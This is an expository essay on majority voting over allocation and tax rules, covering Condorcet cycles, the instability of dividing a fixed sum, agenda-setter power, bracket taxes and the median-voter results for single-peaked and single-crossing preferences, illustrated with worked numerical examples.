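# Majority voting over families of allocation rules: why cycles arise and when one rule can win

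## Allocation rules, majority winners and cycles

An allocation rule is a formula for dividing a sum of money among the members of a group. One example is an income tax whose proceeds go back to the population as cash grants, since it turns what people earn into what they end up with. Another is the clause in a sports league's statutes that splits the television money among the clubs. These formulas differ a lot even between similar groups. *The economics of sportscast revenue sharing* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) reports that Barcelona and Real Madrid each used to take more than 20 per cent of the Spanish football league's broadcasting revenue, whereas the two best-paid English clubs together took 13 per cent of their league's.

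People often have a say in choosing the allocation rules they live under. Citizens vote for parties with rival tax plans. In North American sports leagues, each team has one vote and a national television contract needs near-unanimous support, which favours equal shares. If every voter backs the rule that pays them most, there may be no rule that holds up against every alternative in a majority vote. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, have known this since the eighteenth century. Most collections of rules have no such winner, but economists who work on taxation and revenue sharing have found some that do.

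### A sharing problem and some rules for it

Suppose Ana earns 10, Ben 20 and Cleo 60. Ben has a chronic illness and needs 20 to get by, while Ana and Cleo need 5 each. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2024) study sharing problems of this kind in *Redistribution with Needs*. An allocation is a list of amounts, one per person, that adds up to the total income, which is 90 here. A rule picks exactly one allocation for every possible problem. For example, under the rule "everyone keeps half their income, and the rest is pooled and split equally", the allocation for this problem is 20 for Ana, 25 for Ben and 45 for Cleo.

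| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Need | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Laissez-faire: all keep what they earn | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Full redistribution: all get the mean income | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Need-adjusted full redistribution: needs first, then equal shares of the remainder | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Half laissez-faire, half full redistribution | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The last row is a mixture, a weighted average of two or more rules with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If δ is the weight on laissez-faire, each person gets δ times their own income plus (1 − δ) times the mean income. This is a flat tax at rate 1 − δ with an equal grant for everyone. Varying δ from 0 to 1 gives a family of rules, meaning a set of rules people may vote on, that differ only in the value of δ.

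The formula also works when δ is above 1 or below 0. At δ = 2 it doubles every income and subtracts the mean, so Ana ends up with −10 and Cleo with 90. At δ = −1 it reverses the ranking, leaving Ana with 50 and Cleo with nothing. These rules combine laissez-faire and full redistribution, but they are not mixtures because one of the weights is negative. How far a family extends beyond the range from 0 to 1 affects whether a vote has a winner.

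### What the voters compare

A self-interested voter prefers whichever rule gives them the larger amount. A rule covers every possible list of incomes, but once the actual incomes are known, it reduces to one row of the table. Ana only has to compare her own entries, 10 under laissez-faire and 30 under full redistribution. Voting on rules therefore amounts to voting on the allocations they produce, so Martínez and Moreno-Ternero define winning for R(y, z), the allocation that rule R yields for incomes y and needs z, rather than for R itself.

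Two different rules may produce the same allocation in a particular vote. If all three people earned 30, every mixture of laissez-faire and full redistribution would give each of them 30. The same rule can also win one year and lose the next. With incomes of 10, 20 and 60, Ana and Ben prefer full redistribution to laissez-faire, so full redistribution wins two to one. With incomes of 10, 40 and 40, the mean is still 30, but Ben and Cleo now earn more than that, so laissez-faire wins two to one. These examples assume that people know their incomes when they vote, which is reasonable for next year's tax but much less so for a constitution.

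### Unbeaten, or better than every rival

When there are more than two options, social choice theorists compare them in pairs. Option x beats option y if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner, named after the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794). A Condorcet winner need not be the most common first choice. In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. Eight voters rank A first and only six rank C first, but C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

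The literature on allocation rules uses a weaker idea. A majority winner is a rule that no other rule in the family beats, where beating a rule means making more than half of all voters strictly better off. A family has a majority voting equilibrium if it has a majority winner for every problem. The winner may differ between problems, but the family has no equilibrium if there is even one list of incomes without a majority winner.

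Several rules in a family can be majority winners at once, and sometimes every rule is. For example, if four people with incomes 10, 20, 40 and 50 vote on mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution, the two with incomes below the mean of 30 want more redistribution and the two above it want less. Every vote between two mixtures ends two to two, so every mixture is a majority winner.

When some voters are indifferent, a rule can lose every pairwise vote and still count as a majority winner. Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 30 and 60. The mean is again 30, so the two people in the middle get 30 under every mixture of full redistribution and laissez-faire. The two poorest gain from more redistribution and the richest loses, so full redistribution beats every other mixture by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. Laissez-faire loses to every other mixture by the same score.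 But a majority winner is a rule that no other rule beats with the votes of more than half of all voters, and two out of five is not more than half. Every mixture, including laissez-faire, is therefore a majority winner.

Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, criticise this kind of leniency. They trace the "at most half of all voters" test to a 1983 paper by Demange and point out that it may admit additional options even when a Condorcet winner exists, including the option that loses every pairwise contest. They also object to the more common relaxation, which requires only that an option beat or tie with each rival, because the same option can then be both a winner and a loser, as in the four-person example. These objections have limited effect on the theory of allocation rules. With an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent between any two rules,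 an unbeaten rule beats all its rivals and the definitions coincide. The definitions can differ when voters split evenly or have exactly the mean income, which is rare in a large population with varied incomes but can easily happen on a small committee.

Definitions of "Condorcet winner" and "majority winner" vary between sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* allows a Condorcet winner to tie with its rivals, but the encyclopedia's article on voting methods does not. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015), uses "majority winner" only for an option that more than half of the voters rank first, which is far stricter than requiring it to be unbeaten.

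### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet's *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* (1785) contains the reason why a majority winner may not exist. Three voters rank three options, which may be three allocation rules:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | x |
| Worst | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, and the defeats form a circle, called a majority cycle. Each voter's own preferences are consistent, since anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The majority's preferences form a cycle because, as Miller stresses, "the majority" is a different pair of people in each contest, and no voter belongs to all three pairs.

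A group in this position can still reach a decision by voting on two options first and then putting the winner against the third. But the outcome depends on the order of voting, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z, whereas if it is between y and z, y wins and then loses to x. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the outcome.

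McGarvey proved in 1953, as Miller recounts, that any pattern of pairwise wins and losses among any number of options, including cycles, can come from some set of consistent individual rankings. A guarantee against cycles therefore has to come from limits on the rankings voters can hold.

Restricting the options is one way to impose such limits, but it does not always help. If the three voters also have a fourth option v, which each of them ranks second, then v beats each of x, y and z by two votes to one and wins despite the cycle among them. Removing v leaves a smaller set with no winner. Whether a restriction helps depends on which options it removes and what kinds of disagreement remain possible among the rest.

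Ana, Ben and Cleo illustrate a restriction that prevents cycles. They vote on laissez-faire, full redistribution and the half-and-half mixture. The mixture is nobody's worst option, because an average of two amounts is never smaller than both of them. The circular pattern in Condorcet's table, where each option is somebody's worst, therefore cannot arise. Economists rely on two general conditions of this type: single-peaked preferences, which order the rules, and single-crossing preferences, which order the voters.

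A family can also lack a winner without any cycle. If δ could take any value, however negative, Ana and Ben would vote to replace any rule with one that took even more from Cleo, so every rule would lose to another without the defeats forming a cycle. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero therefore state their existence result for clubs only for bounded families, in which the adjustable number has a lowest and a highest value.

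### Why principles come before the vote

Most families of rules in this literature come from the axiomatic method, in which social choice theorists write down properties that a reasonable rule should have, called axioms, and prove which rules have them. These theorists rely mainly on two axioms.

Equal treatment of equals requires that people with identical data receive identical amounts. It rules out a formula that favours Ana for being Ana.

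Additivity requires that solving two problems separately and adding the results gives the same amounts as solving them together. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero borrow an illustration from the economist William Thomson. A contractor who wins two renovation jobs and uses one team for both can work out the team's pay job by job or for both jobs at once, and each worker's total should be the same either way. Additivity rules out a tax that exempts the first 30 of income, because somebody who earns 30 in each half of the year pays nothing if the authorities assess each half separately, but pays tax on 30 if they assess the whole year. It also rules out the exemptions and brackets of most actual income taxes.

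Together the two axioms leave little freedom. Set needs aside and take the three-person case. By additivity, the problem with incomes 10, 20 and 60 splits into three simpler ones in which only one person earns anything. In the first, Ana earns 10 and keeps some share of it. Ben and Cleo both earn nothing, so they must split the rest equally. The same reasoning applies to Ben's 20 and Cleo's 60. Ana and Ben must keep the same share, because if they earned the same amount and Cleo earned nothing, equal treatment would require them to end up with equal amounts. (A further condition, that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the amounts, lets the share stay constant as incomes grow.) Only the size of this share remains open. If everyone keeps two thirds and the other two split the remaining third, Ana gets 20, Ben 25 and Cleo 45, which is the half-and-half mixture. Every rule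 that satisfies these conditions is a combination of laissez-faire and full redistribution. Two more axioms, that nobody whose income covers their need ends up below zero and that people with equal needs keep their order of income, rule out values of δ above 1 and below 0.

Adding axioms can narrow the choice of δ between 0 and 1 to a single rule, but people can then disagree about the axioms instead. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero prove that laissez-faire is the only additive rule that meets two conditions: each person's amount covers their need whenever everyone's income covers theirs, and when one person's need rises, neither that person nor anyone with a smaller income net of need loses by it. If the first condition instead guarantees everyone an equal share of the income that remains after all needs are subtracted, the only rule left is full redistribution, at the opposite end of the scale.

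Dividing broadcasting money raises the same difficulty. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero describe a league of three clubs with 4.92 million in revenue, in which the strongest club gets 2.23 million under one well-supported rule and 4 million under another. Because they see no strong consensus on any single rule, they let the clubs vote.

A vote with no prior limits has the opposite defect, because when people may propose any division of a fixed sum, a majority can always replace the current proposal with one it prefers. So the axioms narrow the rules to a family, and people vote on which rule in it to use. Something other than the vote, such as a constitution or a league's statutes, must still back this restriction, because the voters have no selfish reason to respect it. For example, Ana and Ben would do better to take Cleo's 60 and split all 90 between themselves.

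## Why any division of a fixed sum can be outvoted

Suppose Ana and Ben use their majority to take Cleo's 60 and split all 90, at 45 each. Cleo, who now has nothing, can propose 60 for Ben and 30 for herself. She and Ben both gain, so the new division wins by two votes to one. Ana, who has lost her 45, can then make Cleo an offer of her own. The three can never settle the matter by voting, because every division of the 90 loses to some other division.

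### The proof

Suppose n voters, with n at least three, share a fixed sum. Each cares only about their own amount, nobody can end up below zero, and any division may come to a vote. In any division, at least one voter has a positive amount. Taking a little from that voter and sharing it equally among the others keeps the total the same and makes all the others strictly better off. They vote for the change, and their n − 1 votes are a majority because n is at least three. So no division is a majority winner.

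Even an equal split can be outvoted. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have 30 each, the division (28, 31, 31), with amounts listed in that order, wins the votes of Ben and Cleo. With only two voters, whatever one gains the other loses, so every vote ends one to one and every division is a majority winner.

The problem is worse in larger groups. Among a thousand voters, a proposal to take from one voter and divide the gain among the others passes by 999 to 1, so even a rule requiring 99 per cent approval would not stop it. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) use the same step in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* to show that the instability persists under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto.

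### A cycle over 90 units

The quarrel between Ana, Ben and Cleo can return to where it began:

| Division | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben share | 45 | 45 | 0 | |
| Cleo wins Ben over | 0 | 60 | 30 | Ben and Cleo |
| Ana wins Cleo over | 30 | 0 | 60 | Ana and Cleo |
| Ben wins Ana over | 45 | 45 | 0 | Ana and Ben |

Each time, the person with nothing breaks up the majority by offering one of its members a better deal.

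Cycles are unavoidable here, although a missing winner does not always mean a cycle, as the flat taxes with unlimited δ showed. If the money comes in whole units, there are 4,186 ways to divide 90 among three people. In each of them somebody has at least 30, so a proposal to take two units from that person and give one to each of the others will pass. A chain that starts at any division and moves each time to one that beats it can therefore always continue. Because the number of divisions is finite, the chain must eventually return to one it has already passed through.

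### The power of whoever orders the votes

Suppose the three start with equal shares and a chair who favours Cleo chooses what they vote on. The chair first proposes (0, 45, 45), which beats (30, 30, 30) with the votes of Ben and Cleo. The chair then proposes (1, 0, 89), which beats (0, 45, 45) with the votes of Ana and Cleo. Two majority votes have raised Cleo's share from 30 to 89. She cannot get the full 90, because no second voter would gain from a division that leaves everyone else with nothing. The chair must also end the voting there, because (45, 45, 0) would beat (1, 0, 89).

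In the vote that gives Cleo 89, Ana would gain one unit and Ben would lose 45, yet their votes cancel out. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, regards this as a basic limit of voting. Votes record how each person ranks the options, but not directly how one person's gain compares with another's loss. He argues that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when self-interested people divide a cake, and contrasts this with national outrage over a famine, where voters may largely agree.

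If Ben had foreseen the second vote, he would have kept the equal split instead of voting for (0, 45, 45), because the equal split beats (1, 0, 89) with his vote and Ana's. But a chair who faces far-sighted voters can still get (1, 0, 89) passed by swapping the two proposals. If the chair puts (1, 0, 89) to the vote first and (0, 45, 45) second, everyone can work out that the equal split would lose the second vote. The first vote therefore decides whether the group ends up with (1, 0, 89) or (0, 45, 45). Ana prefers one unit to none and Cleo prefers 89 to 45, so (1, 0, 89) wins again.

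Voters who look ahead do limit the chair somewhat. As Ali and colleagues recount, Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that a chair who announces the whole order of votes to such voters in advance can reach only options within two majority steps of the starting point. Ali and colleagues instead study a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. This chair has no vote but may receive money.

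Suppose such a chair has three rounds and starts from (30, 30, 30), with nothing for the chair. Suppose also that voters accept any proposal that leaves them no worse off in the end. It helps to work backwards:

- If the equal split survives to the last round, the chair can take Ana's 30, with Ben and Cleo consenting because they keep theirs.
- One round earlier, the chair can make that same proposal. If it passes, the chair will use the last round to take Ben's 30 as well, with the consent of Cleo and of Ana, who has nothing left to protect. If it fails, Ana loses her 30 in the last round anyway. Ana and Cleo are no worse off either way, so they let it pass.
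- With three rounds to go, the same reasoning adds Cleo's 30. Ana and Ben would end up with nothing whether they accepted or refused.

The chair therefore takes all 90. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough under simple majority rule for any number of voters, since a larger group lets the chair strip nearly half its members of their shares at once. Their proof requires each voter to break the same tie the same way every time, but it allows voters to be less compliant than in this example. The chair has much less power in related models without a deadline, where voters can refuse a proposal because they foresee where it would lead.

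### From Ward to McKelvey

Wittman (2005), in *Voting on Income Redistribution*, traces the instability result to Ward (1961), who showed in *Majority rule and allocation* that majority preferences form cycles when selfish voters choose a distribution of income. Foley (1967) found that a majority winner does exist if voters may choose only among flat taxes on fixed incomes. Klingaman (1969) also examined cyclical majorities in *A note on a cyclical majority problem*, and Hamada (1973), in *A simple majority rule on the distribution of income*, explained in general terms why cycles are everywhere in this kind of problem. They arise whether voters are dividing a cake or a fixed tax bill.

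These results concern money, but the political scientist Richard McKelvey asked how far a chain of majority votes can lead when the options are policies of any kind that vary in several respects at once. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) assumes that each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Under that assumption, either some policy is unbeaten or all policies belong to a single cycle.

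McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, no longer needed the ideal points. He assumed that a tiny change in policy never causes a jump in how a voter rates it, and that no two voters agree on every comparison within any range of policies, however small. Under these conditions, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other.

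Self-interested voters dividing a sum meet both conditions, because Ana cares only about her own amount and Ben only about his. Mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution do not meet them, because Ana and Ben both earn less than the mean and so rank all the mixtures in the same order. The mixtures also vary in only one respect, the weight δ, whereas McKelvey's theorem is about options that vary in several.

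A chain of majority votes can end at an option that is worse for everybody than the one it started from. If (2, 1, 0) is added as a third proposal to the agenda that gave Cleo 89, Ana and Ben both prefer it to (1, 0, 89), so it passes. It throws away 87 of the 90 units and leaves all three people far below the 30 they began with. This can happen only if voters are allowed to waste money, but waste is common in public finance. Wittman's three-person cycle also includes wasteful divisions. Equal shares of 100 lose to (50, 40, 0), which hands out only 90 units. That division loses to (0, 45, 10), which hands out only 55 and loses to equal shares.

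McKelvey's theorem establishes that a path exists, but not that real majorities follow it, since somebody has to propose each step. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, accept that majority cycles are pervasive but think political scientists overrate the difference between having a stable outcome and lacking one. They give an example with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle in which each loses to another by three votes to one. All four voters rank the fifth option third, and it ties two to two with each of the others. The fifth option is a majority winner because nothing beats it, but it also beats nothing, so a group that starts at any other option will never reach it by majority vote.

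### Bracket taxes

Politicians do not propose divisions like (1, 0, 89), and tax laws do not single out citizens by name. Limiting the vote to rules that meet ordinary standards of fairness might therefore be enough to restore a winner. *Voting over piece-wise linear tax methods* (Moreno-Ternero, 2010) tests this idea on the kind of income tax that most countries have, with a rate for each bracket.

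In Moreno-Ternero's model, incomes are fixed and the government must raise a given revenue. Nobody pays a negative tax or more than their income. Someone who earns more than another person pays at least as much tax and keeps at least as much afterwards. The rate within each bracket lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and the tax bill never jumps at the border between brackets. His first theorem is that there is no majority voting equilibrium when voters may choose any schedule that meets these conditions.

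His reasoning adapts the fixed-sum argument. Given a bracket tax, one can usually bend the schedule so that a small group pays more and everybody else pays less, while revenue stays the same. Two brackets already give enough room for this. Say the government needs 60 of the 90 that Ana, Ben and Cleo earn. Each of these schedules raises exactly that:

| Schedule | Ana keeps (earns 10) | Ben keeps (earns 20) | Cleo keeps (earns 60) |
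|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the first 10, 100% above | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% on the first 20, 100% above | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 30% on the first 10, 85% above | 7 | 8.5 | 14.5 |

Ben and Cleo prefer the 40 per cent schedule to the one that leaves everyone with 10. Ana and Cleo prefer the 30 per cent schedule to the 40 per cent one. Ana and Ben prefer the schedule that leaves everyone with 10 to the 30 per cent one, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

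No fourth schedule can win either. If Ana pays no tax, she keeps 10, which leaves 20 for Ben and Cleo. Neither may keep less than Ana, so all three keep 10, and a small tax on Ana can pay for tax cuts for Ben and Cleo. If Ana pays tax and Cleo keeps more than Ben, a slightly higher tax on Cleo can pay for cuts for Ana and Ben. In the remaining case, Ana pays tax and Ben and Cleo keep equal amounts, both more than Ana keeps. A slightly higher tax on Ben can then pay for cuts for Ana and Cleo. In every case two of the three people gain, and a small enough change breaks none of the conditions. This problem therefore has no winning schedule, which is enough to prove the theorem.

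Moreno-Ternero notes an exception. If more than half of the taxpayers pay nothing, no schedule can lower their bills, so no rival can win a majority. This happens with Ana, Ben and Cleo if the government needs only 30. A schedule that exempts the first 30 of income and taxes the rest at 100 per cent takes the whole amount from Cleo, who keeps 30. Only Cleo could gain from a change, so the schedule is a majority winner. This kind of schedule keeps winning until revenue reaches 40, when Cleo is left with 20, the same as Ben, and cannot pay more unless Ben pays too. The result also depends on the ban on negative taxes, since Ana and Ben would otherwise vote themselves grants at Cleo's expense.

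The exception does not give the family a rule that always wins, because no bracket tax exempts more than half of the taxpayers in every problem. The levelling tax comes closest. It cuts the highest incomes down to a common level until it has raised enough. It is the lowest earner's favourite, and it wins when the target is 30. When the target is 60, it leaves everyone with 10, and Ben and Cleo vote it down.

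The fairness conditions do not help because a majority can still use tax brackets to target someone. Nobody can propose a tax on Ben by name, but a schedule can tax incomes around 20 more heavily and those around 10 and 60 more lightly. A flat tax with an equal grant for everyone cannot do that because, with these three incomes, any change in its rate that helps Ana also helps Ben.

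## Two orderings that prevent cycles

Majority voting among Ana, Ben and Cleo cycles when they vote on bracket taxes but produces a clear winner when they vote on flat taxes. Their incomes and motives are the same in both votes, and only the pattern of their rankings differs. Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences are two patterns that produce a winner.

### Rules in a line

The four rules from the opening example give the three these amounts:

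| | Laissez-faire | Half-and-half mixture | Full redistribution | Need-adjusted full redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Cleo | 60 | 45 | 30 | 25 |

From left to right, Ana's amounts rise to 30 and then fall, Ben's rise throughout and Cleo's fall throughout. Preferences are single-peaked if the rules can be placed in a line, as they are here, so that each voter has a best point and likes rules less the further they are from it on either side. The condition doesn't restrict how a voter compares a rule to the left of the best point with one to its right.

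The economist Duncan Black published this condition in 1948, and Kenneth Arrow found it independently, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022). It suits votes on a single number. The paper gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent, who would surprise everyone by ranking 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third.

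Black's theorem is that the median voter's best rule wins. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are lined up by the position of their best rules. Here the order is Cleo, Ana, Ben, so the median voter is Ana, even though she is the poorest of the three. Ana prefers her best rule, full redistribution, to any rule on its left. So does everyone whose best rule is at the same point or further right, because the rule on the left is further from their own best rule in the same direction. With an odd number of voters, these people are more than half. The same argument, with left and right exchanged, applies to rules on its right. Full redistribution therefore beats laissez-faire and the half-and-half mixture with the votes of Ana and Ben, and beats need-adjusted redistribution with the votes of Ana and Cleo.

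Cycles are also impossible among the rules that lose. Suppose three rules x, y and z lie on the line in that order, and x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Any two majorities share a voter, so somebody prefers z to x and x to y. That voter ranks y last, but with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle of three rules last. If the cycle runs the other way, the same argument works with x and z exchanged. The three bracket taxes cannot be placed on such a line because each is somebody's worst. One leaves Ana with 6, another leaves Ben with 8.5, and the third leaves Cleo with 10.

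However, the median voter can be outvoted when their preferred option is not on the ballot. Suppose three voters think the best tax rates are 30, 50 and 54 per cent. If every rate is available, 50 per cent wins. If the ballot offers only 40 and 70 per cent, the voter at 50 may prefer 70, because they would rather have a rate that is too high than one that is too low. The other two may both prefer 40, which then wins. Saporiti and Tohmé construct a similar case with four options in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, finds that the median voter is sure to side with the majority only if one of the two options is that voter's own best or if preferences have a kind of symmetry. For instance, if everybody preferred the nearer rate, voters with a best rate below 55 would choose 40 and those above would choose 70,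 so the median voter could never be in the minority.

### Voters in a line

Preferences are single-crossing if the same ordering of voters works for every pair of rules, with those who prefer one rule at one end and those who prefer the other at the other end. The dividing point may differ from pair to pair. In the table above, the order Cleo, Ana, Ben works because only Ben prefers need-adjusted to full redistribution, and Cleo disagrees with the other two on every other pair.

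Economists can often order voters by a natural trait such as income. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) gives the example of a moderately rich person who prefers a high tax rate to a low one. A poorer person gains more from redistribution, so they should prefer the high rate too. Ordering people by how rich they are is easy, even when it may be hard to order distributions of wealth from left to right.

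With an odd number of voters, the majority ranks every pair of rules as the median voter in this line does. Suppose there are 2k − 1 voters, so voter k has k − 1 people on each side, and suppose voter k prefers x to y. The supporters of y all stand at one end of the line, so everyone on at least one side of voter k also prefers x, which gives x at least k of the 2k − 1 votes. Since voter k's ranking has no cycle, the majority's has none either. Ana's order is full redistribution, need-adjusted redistribution, the half-and-half mixture and laissez-faire, and majority votes among the three people give the same order.

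*The single-crossing property on a tree* (Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko, 2014) gives a proof that shows more clearly what goes wrong in Condorcet's cycle, where no voter belongs to every winning majority. For each pair of rules, the winning majority occupies an unbroken stretch of the line. Any two of these stretches overlap, because each contains more than half of the voters. Stretches of a line that all overlap in pairs must have a point in common, so at least one voter belongs to every winning majority.

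Rothstein calls this person the representative voter. The idea goes back to Roberts's (1977) model of income taxes and to Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*. Economists later stated the condition in several ways, and Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that each version implies or is equivalent to one general single-crossing condition.

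With single-crossing preferences, the rules may differ in any number of features, as long as the voters can be ordered along one line. Black's theorem requires the rules themselves to lie on a line, and Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. Grandmont let the voters differ in several characteristics, such as income and age. Demange (2011) explains in *Majority relation and median representative ordering* that the majority then ranks options as one particular type of person does, provided that person is a median in every direction. This means that on a chart of incomes and ages, every straight line through that person's point must leave half the population on each side, a condition few populations meet.

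### Even numbers and indifferent voters

Suppose the six members of a committee have single-peaked preferences over five rules in the order a, b, c, d, e, and that two of them like a best, one b, two d and one e. Because the number of members is even, there are two middle favourites, b and d. Elkind and colleagues show that every rule from one middle favourite to the other is unbeaten, so b, c and d are all majority winners, although c is nobody's favourite.

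With single-crossing preferences and 2k voters, voters k and k + 1 are in the middle. If both prefer x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of them, and x gets at least k + 1 votes. If they disagree, the dividing point falls between them and the vote is tied k to k. A rule is therefore a majority winner unless both middle voters prefer the same alternative to it, so the favourite of either one is always a majority winner. For example, among four people with incomes of 10, 20, 40 and 50, the middle two are on opposite sides of the mean, so they disagree about every pair of flat taxes, and every flat tax is a majority winner.

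Indifferent voters cause few problems if, for each pair of rules, the ordering places them between the voters who prefer one rule and those who prefer the other. Demange gives an example in which two voters prefer x, two in the middle are indifferent and one prefers y. Five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 30 and 60 split in the same way between full redistribution and laissez-faire. The majority may therefore prefer one of two rules when the median voter is indifferent, but Demange proves that the majority and the median voter never prefer opposite rules. If the median voter has a single best rule, that rule is a Condorcet winner.

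The guarantee fails when the indifferent voters are at one end of the line. Suppose that, of five voters, the two on the left prefer x, the one in the middle prefers y, and the two on the right are indifferent. Then x beats y by two votes to one, although the median voter prefers y. Taxes can produce this pattern because the poorest voters are at one end of the income line and are indifferent between two schedules that both exempt them. But only two of the five voters prefer x, which is too few to stop y from being a majority winner.

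### Neither condition implies the other

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo choose among three new ways to divide 90:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 35 | 20 | 25 |
| Cleo | 15 | 40 | 45 |

Their rankings, from best to worst, are abc for Ana, acb for Ben and cba for Cleo. These are single-crossing in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, because Ana and Ben prefer a to both b and c, Cleo prefers both to a, and only Ana prefers b to c. The rankings are not single-peaked, because the middle rule on a single-peaked line cannot be anyone's worst, and each rule here is somebody's worst (c for Ana, b for Ben, a for Cleo). The majority ranks the rules acb, as Ben does.

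Rankings can also be single-peaked without being single-crossing. Suppose three voters rank four rules bacd, bcda and cbad, from best to worst. These rankings are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, because the first two voters like b best and rank c above d, and the third likes c best and ranks b above a. The rankings are not single-crossing, because that would require an order of the voters in which the middle one is never alone on any pair of rules. Here the first voter alone prefers a to c, the second alone prefers d to a, and the third alone prefers c to b, so no voter can be in the middle. Rule b still wins, as Black's theorem implies, but the majority ranks the rules bcad, and no voter has that ranking.

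In this second example all three voters prefer b to a, which could not happen if both rules shared out the same sum. If three people share a fixed sum and none of them is indifferent between any two rules, single-peaked preferences are always single-crossing. Somebody must prefer the leftmost rule to its neighbour, because the neighbour cannot give everyone more of a fixed sum. Since preferences are single-peaked, that person ranks all the rules from left to right. By the same argument, somebody ranks them from right to left. On each pair of rules, the third person agrees with one of these two, and so fits between them.

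Five people are enough to break this link. If the three voters share 100 with two others, who rank the rules abcd and dcba, the amounts could be:

| Ranking | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bacd | 22 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| bcda | 10 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| cbad | 15 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| abcd | 45 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| dcba | 8 | 10 | 18 | 50 |

The five rankings are single-peaked but not single-crossing, because the first three people still cannot be put in a suitable order.

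The two conditions also differ in how much variety they allow. Ten rules can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. By Elkind and colleagues' formulas, 512 of these rankings are single-peaked on any given line, while a single-crossing group can contain at most 46 different rankings. However, single-crossing does not restrict the shape of any one person's ranking. This is useful in studying income taxes, because people who work less when taxes rise may have preferences over tax rates with more than one peak. Economists also know of a family of tax rules with kinks that satisfies only one of the two conditions.

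### Infinitely many rules

A family of rules described by an adjustable number usually has infinitely many members. Both proofs still hold because they compare only two rules at a time, but the median voter may not have a best rule.

Suppose three people earn 10, 40 and 40 and vote on mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution, where the weight δ on laissez-faire is at least 0 and less than 1. The two who earn 40 always want a higher δ. The three people's preferences are single-crossing, and majority preferences contain no cycle. But no rule wins, because each loses to one with a slightly higher δ. If δ can also equal 1, laissez-faire wins. If δ has no upper limit, there is again no winner.

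A jump in what people receive can also remove the best rule. If a voter's amount rises as the tax rate approaches 50 per cent but drops at exactly 50, because some grant lapses there, that voter always prefers a rate a little closer to 50 and has no favourite. Neither problem arises if the adjustable number ranges over an interval that includes both endpoints and each person's amount changes without jumps. The extreme value theorem then guarantees that each person's amount has a highest value somewhere in the interval, although only the median voter needs a best rule.

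### Whether a false ranking pays

Instead of holding many pairwise votes, a group could ask its members for their rankings and adopt the median of the reported favourites. With single-peaked preferences, nobody can gain by reporting a false ranking, because voters can move the median only away from their own favourite. Saporiti and Tohmé prove the same result for single-crossing preferences, which may have several peaks.

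They order the rules so that, of any two, the supporters of the higher one stand further right in the line of voters. Suppose the median of the honest reports is m, and a voter, Dora, has a favourite f below m. If she names another rule no higher than m, the median doesn't change. If she names a rule above m, the median may rise to some rule m′. If Dora preferred m′ to m, everyone to her right would too. But m is some voter's favourite, so that voter must stand to Dora's left. That voter prefers m to f, so everyone further right does too, including Dora, which contradicts f being her favourite. The proof for a favourite above m is the same with the directions reversed. Saporiti and Tohmé also show that a group of voters cannot all gain by coordinating false reports.

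The result requires voters to report complete rankings, and those rankings must be single-crossing. If Ana, Ben and Cleo name only a favourite among a, b and c, Ben may gain by misreporting. Suppose Ana names b and Cleo names c. If Ben honestly names a, the median is b, which gives him 20, his lowest amount. If he names c, the outcome is c and he gets 25. The requirement excludes this case, because no ranking with b at the top is single-crossing with Ben's and Cleo's.

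Saporiti and Tohmé also propose a simpler procedure, in which the voters elect one of themselves by pairwise majority votes and the winner chooses the rule. This in effect limits the vote to rules that are some voter's favourite, and single-crossing preferences are always single-peaked on those rules.

### Winners without either line

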